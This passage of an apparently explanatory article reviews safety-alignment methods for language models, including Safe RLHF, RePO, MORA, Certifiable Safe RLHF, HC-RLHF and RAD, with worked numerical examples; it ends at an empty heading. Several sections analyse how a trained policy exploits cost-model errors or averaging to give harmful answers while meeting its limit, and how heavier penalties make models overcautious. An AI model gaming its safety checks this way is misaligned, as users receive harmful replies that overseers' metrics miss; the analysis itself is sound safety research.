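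The team also used direct preference optimisation to train a Llama-3 model on the best and worst of these responses. When the model learned the two goals one after the other, at least 97.5% of its responses were harmless, but its helpfulness win rate was between 34% and 46%, below the starting model's 50%. Learning both goals at once gave a helpfulness win rate of 53–54%, regardless of how many responses the team had sampled, while training for helpfulness alone gave 68%.

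These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. All the samples for a prompt came from the same model, so drawing more of them only improves the odds of finding a rare good response. If the model rarely writes responses that are both safe and useful, the test can't show whether the limit comes from the prompt or from the model itself.

The limit on how helpful a safe response can be depends as much on the definition of helpfulness as on the prompt. The rating instructions told the rater to ignore danger entirely when judging helpfulness. If a prompt asks how to build a bomb, the most helpful response is then bomb-making instructions that work, so no safe response can get the highest helpfulness score.

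An example in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) suggests that safe responses to the same harmful request can differ in how helpful they are. Asked for sexually explicit writing, a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused. A version trained with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness also declined, but offered a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere. Both responses avoid the explicit content, and the second is more useful. This is a single example picked by the authors.

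### Rewriting the prompts

Huang and colleagues' remedy, which they call MORA, changes the prompts so that one response can do well on both goals:

1. Find safety prompts whose responses average below 3.5 for helpfulness.
2. Pair each one with an unrelated harmless request, and have a language model merge the two into a natural-sounding message, in four versions.
3. Have the model being trained answer each version eight times. Drop any version whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
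4. Score the rest with a reward model. Keep the version with the largest gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and use those two as a preference pair.

In one merged prompt, the user asks how to get a legally parked car towed, complains about the lack of parking, and then asks about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy tries to correct. A good response declines to help get the car towed and answers the therapy question.

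The team used 5,856 of these pairs in place of ordinary safety data. The Llama-3 model trained on both goals together was harmless on 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of openly harmful prompts, and had a 79% win rate for helpfulness on AlpacaEval. The closest competitor on harmlessness reached 95%, with a win rate of 69%.

Some of this gain could come from using fresh responses rather than from rewriting the prompts. The earlier experiment is a rough control, since it used fresh responses to unaltered prompts and reached at most 54% for helpfulness. It also used a different helpfulness dataset, which might account for about 9 of the 25 points, judging by the results of training for helpfulness alone on each dataset. That still leaves a substantial difference, and rewriting is a plausible cause.

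The trade-off remained, however. The win rate for helpfulness was 73% when training covered harmlessness first and helpfulness second, but 64% when the order was reversed. Harmlessness stayed above 99% either way. Huang and colleagues describe their method as robust to the order, but the nine-point drop in helpfulness is noticeable.

Rewriting the prompt mostly changes the task. A response to the merged prompt is helpful because it answers the therapy question and harmless because it still refuses the request about the car. The model usefully learns not to reject a whole message because of one harmful request. But the question about dangerous household chemicals is a single request, so it has no separate harmless part to answer.

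The tests can't show whether the training helps with such questions. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests and AlpacaEval of ordinary ones, so a model can do well on both without handling the requests in between. Results on XSTest would have been more informative. One example in the paper suggests that what the model learns carries over to single requests. When asked only how to make a bomb, a Mistral model trained with MORA refused and offered to explain how to do chemistry experiments safely.

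### Telling the explanations apart

Both ideas are older than these studies. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, ranked the ten best models overall separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so models near the top for helpfulness tended to be lower for harmlessness. The paper suggested that some requests put the goals in direct conflict, and that reward models rely on style, favouring detail for helpfulness and refusals for harmlessness.

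The correlation itself is weak support for either idea, because selecting the top ten reward models by overall score tends to produce a negative correlation. A model that is mediocre on one goal gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the benchmark's main results, scores on the two goals tend to rise together.

A more useful comparison keeps the prompts fixed and changes the model. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained three small models on the same mathematics problems, rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity, and tried ten ways of combining the rewards. Accuracy fell well below its peak while another goal improved in 18 of the 20 runs with the two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the 10 runs with Qwen3. The prompts alone can't explain that difference. The goals weren't helpfulness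 and harmlessness, so the result only shows that the model can affect whether goals conflict.

Lu and Jiang's mathematics suggests that a small training step improves a goal if the responses that score higher overall also tend to score higher on that goal, and worsens it if they tend to score lower. The effect therefore depends on which responses the model currently writes. Suppose a model answers a burglary question sometimes with full instructions and sometimes with a flat refusal, and the refusal gets the higher overall score. Training will then make the model less helpful. Another model might answer the same question sometimes with a flat refusal and sometimes with a refusal that suggests what to do when locked out of one's own home. If the refusal with the suggestion scores higher overall, training will make that model more helpful without making it less safe.

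The shared-neuron explanation would gain support if mixing reduced accuracy less in larger reward models trained on the same comparisons. This happened in the SmolLM2 family but not in GPT-2. Training a policy with separate reward and cost models would be a stronger test, because the two models share no neurons. If that policy became more helpful on the same prompts without becoming more harmful, shared neurons were at least part of the problem.

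The prompt explanation predicts little improvement from separate models, and researchers could test it without training anything. They could ask skilled writers for the best safe response they can write to each prompt, then have other people rate those responses on both goals. High ratings on both would mean that a good response was possible and the model didn't produce it. If even the best human responses rated poorly for helpfulness, a better reward model couldn't remove the conflict, and developers would still have to decide how much help to give up.

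## Safe RLHF: harmlessness as a limit on average cost

If helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other inside one reward model, one remedy is to train two models. In *Safe RLHF* (October 2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. They then trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit.

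Many later methods build on Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a limit on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as an already trained model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still used the Peking team's released reward and cost models to test a new training algorithm.

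### Separate labels for each goal

Raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they never had to decide which goal mattered more. A detailed answer to someone who wants to become a serial killer could rank high for helpfulness, rank low for harmlessness and be labeled unsafe.

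Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. When the team asked for a single overall preference on the same kind of data, agreement fell to 62%, and the researchers approved fewer than 80% of the labels they checked, down from at least 90%. Even with separate questions, raters disagreed about a third of the time, although the team had selected these 70 people from about 200 candidates.

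The team also trained a policy on the overall preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This comparison comes close to testing whether shared neurons cause the conflict between the goals, but it can't show whether they do because the labels and the training method changed along with the models.

### A zero point for harm

A limit on cost needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to fix it. For a pair in which raters found $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model's loss is

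$$-\log\sigma(c(y_1)-c(y_2))\;-\;\log\sigma(s_1\,c(y_1))\;-\;\log\sigma(s_2\,c(y_2))$$

Here $c$ is the cost, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

Suppose both responses are safe and the model gives them costs of −1 and −3. The comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms add up to 0.36. If both costs rise by two points, to +1 and −1, the comparison term stays at 0.13 but the sum of the label terms rises to 1.63. Training therefore pushes the costs back down.

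The label terms also fit the Bradley-Terry model. Marking a response unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than an imaginary response with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

### The limit and its multiplier

The team's original aim was for every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. In the version of the paper that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, they explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses. They settled for a limit $b$ on the average:

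$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le b$$

Training enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, by repeating three steps:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they have a high reward minus λ times their cost. The team divides this quantity by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't also mean larger training steps.
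3. The team updates λ using $\bar c$, a running average of the measured costs:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c-b)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast λ changes. With $\alpha=0.04$, the value used in the later rounds, and λ at 1, an average cost five points over the limit raises λ by 22% in one update, and an average five points under lowers it by 18%. Because λ also appears on the right-hand side, it moves slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.1, an average cost five points over the limit raises λ by only 2%. A policy that has stayed within the limit for a long time could therefore exceed it for many updates before the penalty becomes strong again.

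### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful responses to about half of the test prompts. In each round they collected responses from the latest policy, had raters label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy further. From the second round they also attacked the latest policy and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. They collected fresh comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Anthropic's 2022 team had done so only for helpfulness.

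| Round | Response pairs | Pairs with two unsafe responses | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,335 | 44% | 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 30,523 | 21% | −3 | 85% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 6% | −3 | 86% |

Safe and unsafe responses were harder to tell apart in the later rounds. By then the cost model was wrong about roughly one response in seven, and the team had lowered the limit from 0 to −3, which leaves some room for error.

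The raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When people compared responses directly, the final policy scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively.

These are large improvements, and a policy that refused everything could hardly have achieved the first. But the team wrote or selected the test prompts itself, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts. Results were less consistent in an outside test. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare the released policies with the starting model on ordinary requests. The policies from rounds one and three won about 60% of the comparisons for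 helpfulness, but the one from round two won 40%. The stricter limit introduced in round two can't fully explain this lower score, because round three had the same limit.

### Was the moving weight responsible?

Dai and colleagues compared their method with a weighted sum, using seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting policies below the Safe RLHF policy.

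This result needs explaining, because in theory a limit and a fixed weight can produce the same policy. If the policy is flexible enough, the best policy under the limit is also the best one for a fixed weight equal to the value at which λ settles. The adaptive method might have done better because it found a weight that the team's coarse grid missed, or because it changed the weight during training, when the policy was still far from its optimum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The adaptive method is still useful, since a developer who can state an acceptable average cost doesn't have to guess the weight that achieves it.

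### When the cost model is wrong

Suppose a policy can give three replies to a risky question, all equally likely before training. If β and λ are 1 and the limit is 0, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $e^{r-c}$.

| Reply | Reward | True cost | Probability with correct costs | Probability if the full answer is scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 1 | 21% | 67% |
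| Partial answer | 1 | −1 | 58% | 24% |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | 21% | 9% |

With correct costs, the partial answer is the most likely. If the cost model instead gives the full answer a cost of −1 rather than 1, perhaps because the answer opens with a safety warning, the full answer becomes the most likely. The measured average cost is then about −1.09, well within the limit, but the true average is about +0.24, which exceeds it.

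The multiplier λ can't correct this because it responds only to measured cost. The measured average is below zero, so λ falls. As λ approaches zero, the full answer's probability rises to 71% and the true average cost rises to about +0.38. A stricter limit of −1 would not help, because the measured average of −1.04 would still satisfy it.

Raising λ by hand would do little good either. The full and partial answers now have the same measured cost, so the harmful full answer stays about 2.7 times as likely as the partial one at any λ. A heavier penalty only makes the model refuse more often, which would leave it overcautious.

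To find the mistake, someone has to label the policy's new responses or check them with a judge that doesn't share the cost model's error. Safe RLHF labeled new responses in its second and third rounds, but within a round the cost model stays fixed while the policy changes.

### How an average hides failures

Even with a correct cost model, a limit on average cost can allow frequent harmful replies. In the example with correct costs, λ = 1 gives an average cost of −0.79, which is below the limit of zero, so λ falls until it settles at about 0.34. The average cost is then zero, which meets the limit, but the policy gives the harmful full answer 54% of the time, the partial answer 39% and the refusal 7%.

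*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

Their method, RePO, replaces each response's cost with $\max(c,0)$ before taking the average, so every safe response counts as zero and can't offset an unsafe one. The penalty weight never falls, and it keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any response in the batch has a positive cost.

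In the three-reply example with correct costs, a high enough weight nearly eliminates the full answer and leaves about 88% partial answers and 12% refusals. Refusals are rarer than with the original penalty at λ = 1 because RePO doesn't favor a cost of −2 over a cost of −1. But if the cost model mistakenly gives the full answer a cost of −1, RePO applies no penalty, and the full answer makes up 71% of replies.

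Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
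| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost seven points below zero, but 23% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to 9% and slightly raised the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF had lowered.

Part of RePO's advantage on Llama may come from stronger overall pressure to reduce cost, since its average cost was also much lower. The Alpaca results are a fairer comparison because the average costs are close, and the share of unsafe responses still fell from 9% to 4%. However, the same cost model was used to train the RePO policies and grade these responses, so the grades can't reveal its errors. GPT-4 rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses unsafe, but mostly on other prompts, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable.

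Averages can also hide a weakness in one type of harm. In February 2025, Tran and colleagues tested the released Safe RLHF policies on 4,488 red-teaming prompts in 16 broad categories. MD-Judge, a model trained to classify responses as safe or unsafe, rated the third-round policy's responses safe for at least 94% of the prompts in each of 15 categories, but for only 62% in the adult content category. The average across all 16 categories was 96%.

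The measured size of this weakness depends on the judge. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, rated the same policy's responses to the adult prompts safe 93% of the time. The policy scored lowest on adult content under both judges, so the weakness is probably real, but the judges differ in how much sexual content they allow. The second-round policy did better in this category under both judges, but it had also become less helpful than the starting model.

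Adult content was neither unusually scarce nor unusually badly labelled in the training data, so these factors don't seem to explain the weak score. When Tran and colleagues trained their own models more strongly for safety, the adult-content score improved, but helpfulness often fell. Measuring each category separately is easy once developers know which categories to measure, but predicting which will stay weak seems much harder.

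### Certifiable Safe RLHF

The last challenge, from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, concerns both the cost model and the multiplier. They argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The reply says it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, and the cost model rates it unsafe. The model also gives an unsafe rating to a firm refusal to help someone steal government data, apparently because the refusal mentions danger and unethical behaviour.

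They then ran the cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 58%, far below the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues had measured. The result is also hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, in which the first-round cost model rated 91% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses safe. Differences in the prompts or the version of the cost model might explain some of the discrepancy. A rescaled score or a misplaced cut-off would also make a cost model flag nearly everything, whatever words the responses contained. The lock-picking example is consistent with keyword sensitivity, but the overall error rate is weak evidence for it.

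Pandit and colleagues also blame the loss function. If raters rank one safe response as more harmful than another, the comparison term raises the first response's cost, possibly above zero. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their calculation, a safe response ends up with a cost of about +0.1. But they count each label once, while the loss that Dai and colleagues published counts it once for every pair that includes the response. With the labels counted that way, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is safe.

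#### Absolute labels

Their alternative cost model is a classifier that outputs a number from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) without making comparisons. It was trained on 2,500 prompts and responses, each labeled safe or unsafe. When the team trained it on Safe RLHF's data instead, it classified 97% of the 1,000 test examples correctly.

The new loss may not explain the whole result, because the classifier started from Llama 2 Chat, a newer model that already had safety training. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. The two teams used different data and base models, so it is unclear which kind of cost model is better in general.

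Absolute labels also depend on where the line between safe and unsafe is. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user seems to intend. One response suggested that citizens in a dystopian story might get information past surveillance with secret codes, private networks or messages in bottles. A human labeled it unsafe, and the cost model gave it 0.99. Under this rule, an answer explaining which household chemicals are dangerous to mix might well count as unsafe too. If so, a more accurate cost model would make the policy refuse such questions more reliably.

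#### A fixed penalty

The second change removes the moving multiplier. Certifiable Safe RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-b\big)$$

where λ keeps the same value throughout training, 20 in the main experiments. The penalty is zero while a batch's average cost is within the limit and applies at full strength when the average exceeds it. RePO also sets negative values to zero, but it does so for each response before averaging. Here the averaging comes first, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

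To separate the effects of the two changes, the team trained four policies and had people judge the policies' responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test of harmful requests.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57% | 47% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Absolute labels | Moving multiplier | 71% | 64.5% |
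| Absolute labels | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Each change improved safety, and together they raised it by 34.5 percentage points, more than the 24.5-point sum of their separate gains. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. However, some of the cost model's training examples were modelled on JailbreakBench, which may have made this test easier for the new method. The difference was smaller when people compared complete systems on 1,172 of the team's own prompts. They preferred the new policy to Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness.

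Developers who use a fixed penalty also still have to choose its weight, λ. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. At 30, every response scored as safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply.

#### What the certificate covers

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If every reward has absolute value at most $R_{\max}$ and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. The proof assumes that the average reward isn't negative; if it can be, the minimum λ doubles.

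The weight used in training is probably too small for this guarantee to be useful. If rewards can reach 20, then λ = 20 gives $\varepsilon=1$, a bound that every policy meets because costs range from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require a λ of at least 400. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they use a moderate weight and don't take $R_{\max}$ into account. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

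Even with a large enough weight, Safe RLHF guarantees only that the average cost stays within the limit. A policy could meet a limit of 0.5 by giving certainly unsafe responses half the time and certainly safe ones the other half. In the three-reply example with correct costs, any fixed penalty above about 0.34 leads to the same policy as Safe RLHF, and that policy gives the harmful full answer 54% of the time.

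The certificate does not cover errors in the cost model, because the cost in the theorem is the learned score, not the true harm. If the cost model assigns the full answer a cost of −1, the measured average cost is always within the limit and the penalty is zero for every value of λ. The policy then satisfies the theorem even though its true average cost is above the limit.

An appendix does allow for errors in the scores, but only in a separate procedure that generates several responses and picks one by its score. The analysis assumes a known bound on the average squared error, and it limits how far the chosen responses fall short of the best combined score, not how often they cause harm. Pandit and colleagues leave protecting policy training against noisy reward and cost estimates to future work.

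## Stricter limits: confidence bounds and control of the worst cases

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of a policy's responses, but training estimates that average from a sample, so the true average may be higher. Even when the estimate is right, a policy with a low average cost can still produce a few very harmful responses. A research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst has developed a successor to Safe RLHF for each problem. HC-RLHF (June 2025) returns a trained model only if it passes a statistical test on prompts kept out of training. RAD (March 2026) compares the full distribution of a policy's costs with that of the starting model, and can put most of the weight on the worst responses.

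### A test the model can fail

HC-RLHF, short for High-Confidence Safe RLHF, comes from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. It applies the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

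$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with a positive value meaning too much of it. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable model. UMass' *AI Safety*, a website about the framework, explains that the guarantee is only probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

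Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, because it kept the existing treatment until the data supported a change with enough confidence.

In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the policy's average cost minus a limit, $\tau$. The procedure has three steps:

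1. Split the prompts into a training set and a smaller test set.
2. Train the policy to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost within the limit.
3. Have the finished policy answer the test prompts, score the responses with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found".

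The bound in the last step comes from Student's t-test:

$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost on $m$ test prompts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs. The multiplier $t$ is about 1.28 when $\delta$ is 0.1 and $m$ is large.

Suppose the limit is 0, and a model's test responses have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, the number the team used, the margin is 0.10, so the bound is −0.10 and the model passes. With only 100 prompts, the margin is 0.65, so the bound is +0.45 and the same model fails, because 100 prompts are too few to tell whether it is safe.

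After a failure, the developer can keep the previous model or collect more data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a middle option between accepting and rejecting a new policy. Its method limits how much more likely any response can be under the new policy than under a known safe policy. It uses the safe policy's past results to choose the loosest limit that keeps expected harm within a stated tolerance.

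### Training with a safety margin

A policy that training leaves exactly at the limit would pass the test only about one time in ten. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a stricter condition:

$$\bar c+K(\delta)\,s\le\tau,\qquad K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

$B$ is the number of responses in a training batch. The team found by experiment that the factors 4 and 2 gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. The factors inflate the margin because training checks the cost repeatedly on the same data, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

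The inflation is large. The reported settings imply batches of 128 responses, which makes $K$ about 0.50. A policy whose costs have a standard deviation of 5 must therefore average about −2.5 to satisfy a limit of 0, while the final test requires an average of only about −0.1. A developer could get much of the same effect by running Safe RLHF with a limit of −2.5.

The difference is that this margin grows with the spread of the costs. Two policies might both have an average cost of −2, with standard deviations of 3 and 6. The pessimistic estimates are −0.5 for the steadier policy, which meets the limit, and +1 for the more variable one, which doesn't. This discourages a policy from offsetting harmful responses with very safe ones, which Peng and colleagues called "safety compensation". The method is imprecise, however, because a few exceptionally safe responses also raise the standard deviation.

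### Acceptance and violation rates

To check the guarantee, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with a limit of 0 and $\delta$ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 resampled training examples. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee.

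It provides less evidence about the safety test, which never had to reject a model, apparently because the margin in training kept every model within the limit. The paper doesn't report 30 matching runs of Safe RLHF, and those might also have produced no violations.

In a second, harder experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B with each method under limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 training examples. Safe RLHF met the three looser limits but exceeded −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each method had only one run per limit, too few to estimate its failure rate. The results do show the purpose of the test, since Safe RLHF returns a model even if it exceeds the limit.

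GPT-4o-mini also compared the two Llama models' responses to 100 unseen prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF on harmlessness for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF for 29, with 25 ties. On helpfulness, the count was 55 to 30, with 15 ties. Results with Qwen2.5-3B were similar. A stricter safety limit wouldn't normally make a model more helpful, so the helpfulness gain probably has another cause. HC-RLHF uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which might account for it.

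### What a 10% failure probability means

The guarantee means that the whole procedure returns an unsafe model in at most 10% of runs, counting runs that return nothing as safe. It does not mean that at least 90% of the returned models are safe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, the test could pass up to one in ten of them without breaking the guarantee, and every model it passed would be unsafe.

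Retrying weakens the protection further. If a developer keeps training slightly unsafe models and tests each one on fresh prompts, there is up to a 65% chance that one will pass within ten attempts. Reusing the same prompts doesn't solve this because, as Prinster and colleagues explain, choosing among candidates by estimated risk favours those whose risk is underestimated. A developer who expects to need several attempts should divide $\delta$ among them in advance.

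The guarantee also covers only the model's average cost, so a model that passes can still give some users harmful answers.

### Comparing the whole range of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the new policy's costs with the starting model's at every level, from the safest responses to the most harmful.

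The comparison uses *quantiles*. If the 90% quantile of a policy's costs is 4, then 90% of its responses have a cost of 4 or less. One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its quantiles are at least as high at every level. Higher costs mean more harm, so the aim is for the starting model's costs to dominate the new policy's. The new policy is then no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given level of harm.

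Often neither distribution dominates, because a policy has improved at some levels and got worse at others. RAD therefore measures the improvement and requires it to reach a chosen amount, $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, and $w(q)$ is the weight on that quantile. Chittepu and colleagues call this a measure of dominance violation because it measures how far the new policy's costs are from dominating the starting model's. The developer wants a large violation in this direction.

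An invented example with five equally likely responses shows how much the weights matter. The last three columns give the measured improvement over the starting model.

| Model | Costs, lowest to highest | Average cost | Equal weights | Weights rising as 2q | Worst fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −4, −2, 0, 4, 12 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Policy X | −8, −7, −6, −3, 14 | −2 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
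| Policy Y | −5, −3, −2, −1, 1 | −2 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 11 |

X and Y have the same average cost, so a limit on the average doesn't distinguish between them. X's worst response is more harmful than the starting model's, while Y has nearly eliminated serious harm. With equal weights, RAD's measure ranks X slightly above Y, because it counts X's improvements and ignores the two-point increase in the cost of its worst response. Putting more weight on the high quantiles reverses the ranking.

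Each choice of weights gives a different summary of risk. Equal weights give the ordinary average. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) puts all the weight on one quantile, such as the 90% quantile, so it doesn't measure how bad the costs beyond it are. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages everything beyond that quantile, so at the 90% level it is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. CVaR is one of the *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the quantiles in which the weight never falls as the cost rises. VaR isn't one, because its weight drops back to zero above the chosen quantile.

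Other weightings fall between the average and CVaR. The exponential weights that the team used give the worst tenth of responses about 27% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weights and 100% under CVaR. The developer of a medical assistant might want something close to CVaR, while the developer of a fiction-writing tool might prefer flatter weights.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) had already used training on the worst cases to reduce toxic text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input, whereas RAD needs a separate training run for each choice of weights.

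### Two gaps in the dominance limit

Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that risk falls by $\kappa$. The true reduction in weighted risk is the measured improvement minus the weighted deterioration at any quantiles that got worse. For policy X with equal weights, that is 4.4 minus 0.4, or 4.0. Chittepu and colleagues say the deterioration typically approaches zero as training proceeds, but the limit doesn't require this.

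RAD also pools the responses to all prompts before comparing them. For example, the starting model might answer a question about weapons at a cost of 5 and a question about cleaning products at a cost of −5, while a new policy answers them at −6 and 4. Sorted from low to high, the new policy's costs (−6 and 4) are each lower than the starting model's (−5 and 5), so it satisfies stochastic dominance even though its answer about cleaning products has become nine points more harmful.

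Liu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst share of the policy's possible responses. This detects a policy that usually answers a question safely but occasionally doesn't. But they then average over prompts, so a prompt that always gets a harmful answer can still be hidden among many safe ones. Pooling is better at exposing such a prompt.

### How RAD trains the policy

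A training step has to turn a comparison between two distributions into a score for each response. RAD does it as follows:

1. Sample responses from the policy, score them with the cost model and calculate the quantiles of their costs. Compare these with the starting model's quantiles.
2. Work out how much the measured improvement would grow if each of the policy's quantiles fell slightly.
3. Add a bonus to a response's helpfulness score for every quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. The bonus is larger for quantiles that matter more to the measure.
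4. Use reinforcement learning to make the responses with the highest totals more likely.

A very safe response falls below all the quantiles and receives every bonus, while the most harmful responses receive few or none. The Lagrange multiplier λ scales the bonuses to enforce the required improvement, $\kappa$.

The second step uses *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for moving probability from each value to each other value. The unweighted measure equals this smallest total when moving probability from the new policy's cost $x$ to the starting model's cost $y$ has a penalty of $\max(0, y-x)$. In an exact solution, a tiny change in one cost can abruptly change which values are matched, which makes the training signal erratic. RAD solves a smoothed version that spreads each match over nearby values.

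When the policy is already clearly worse than the starting model at some quantile, the measure is zero there and stays zero after a small improvement. During training, the policy therefore gets almost no direct reward for improving at that quantile, although pressure to improve at other quantiles may help.

### RAD's results on Qwen2.5-3B

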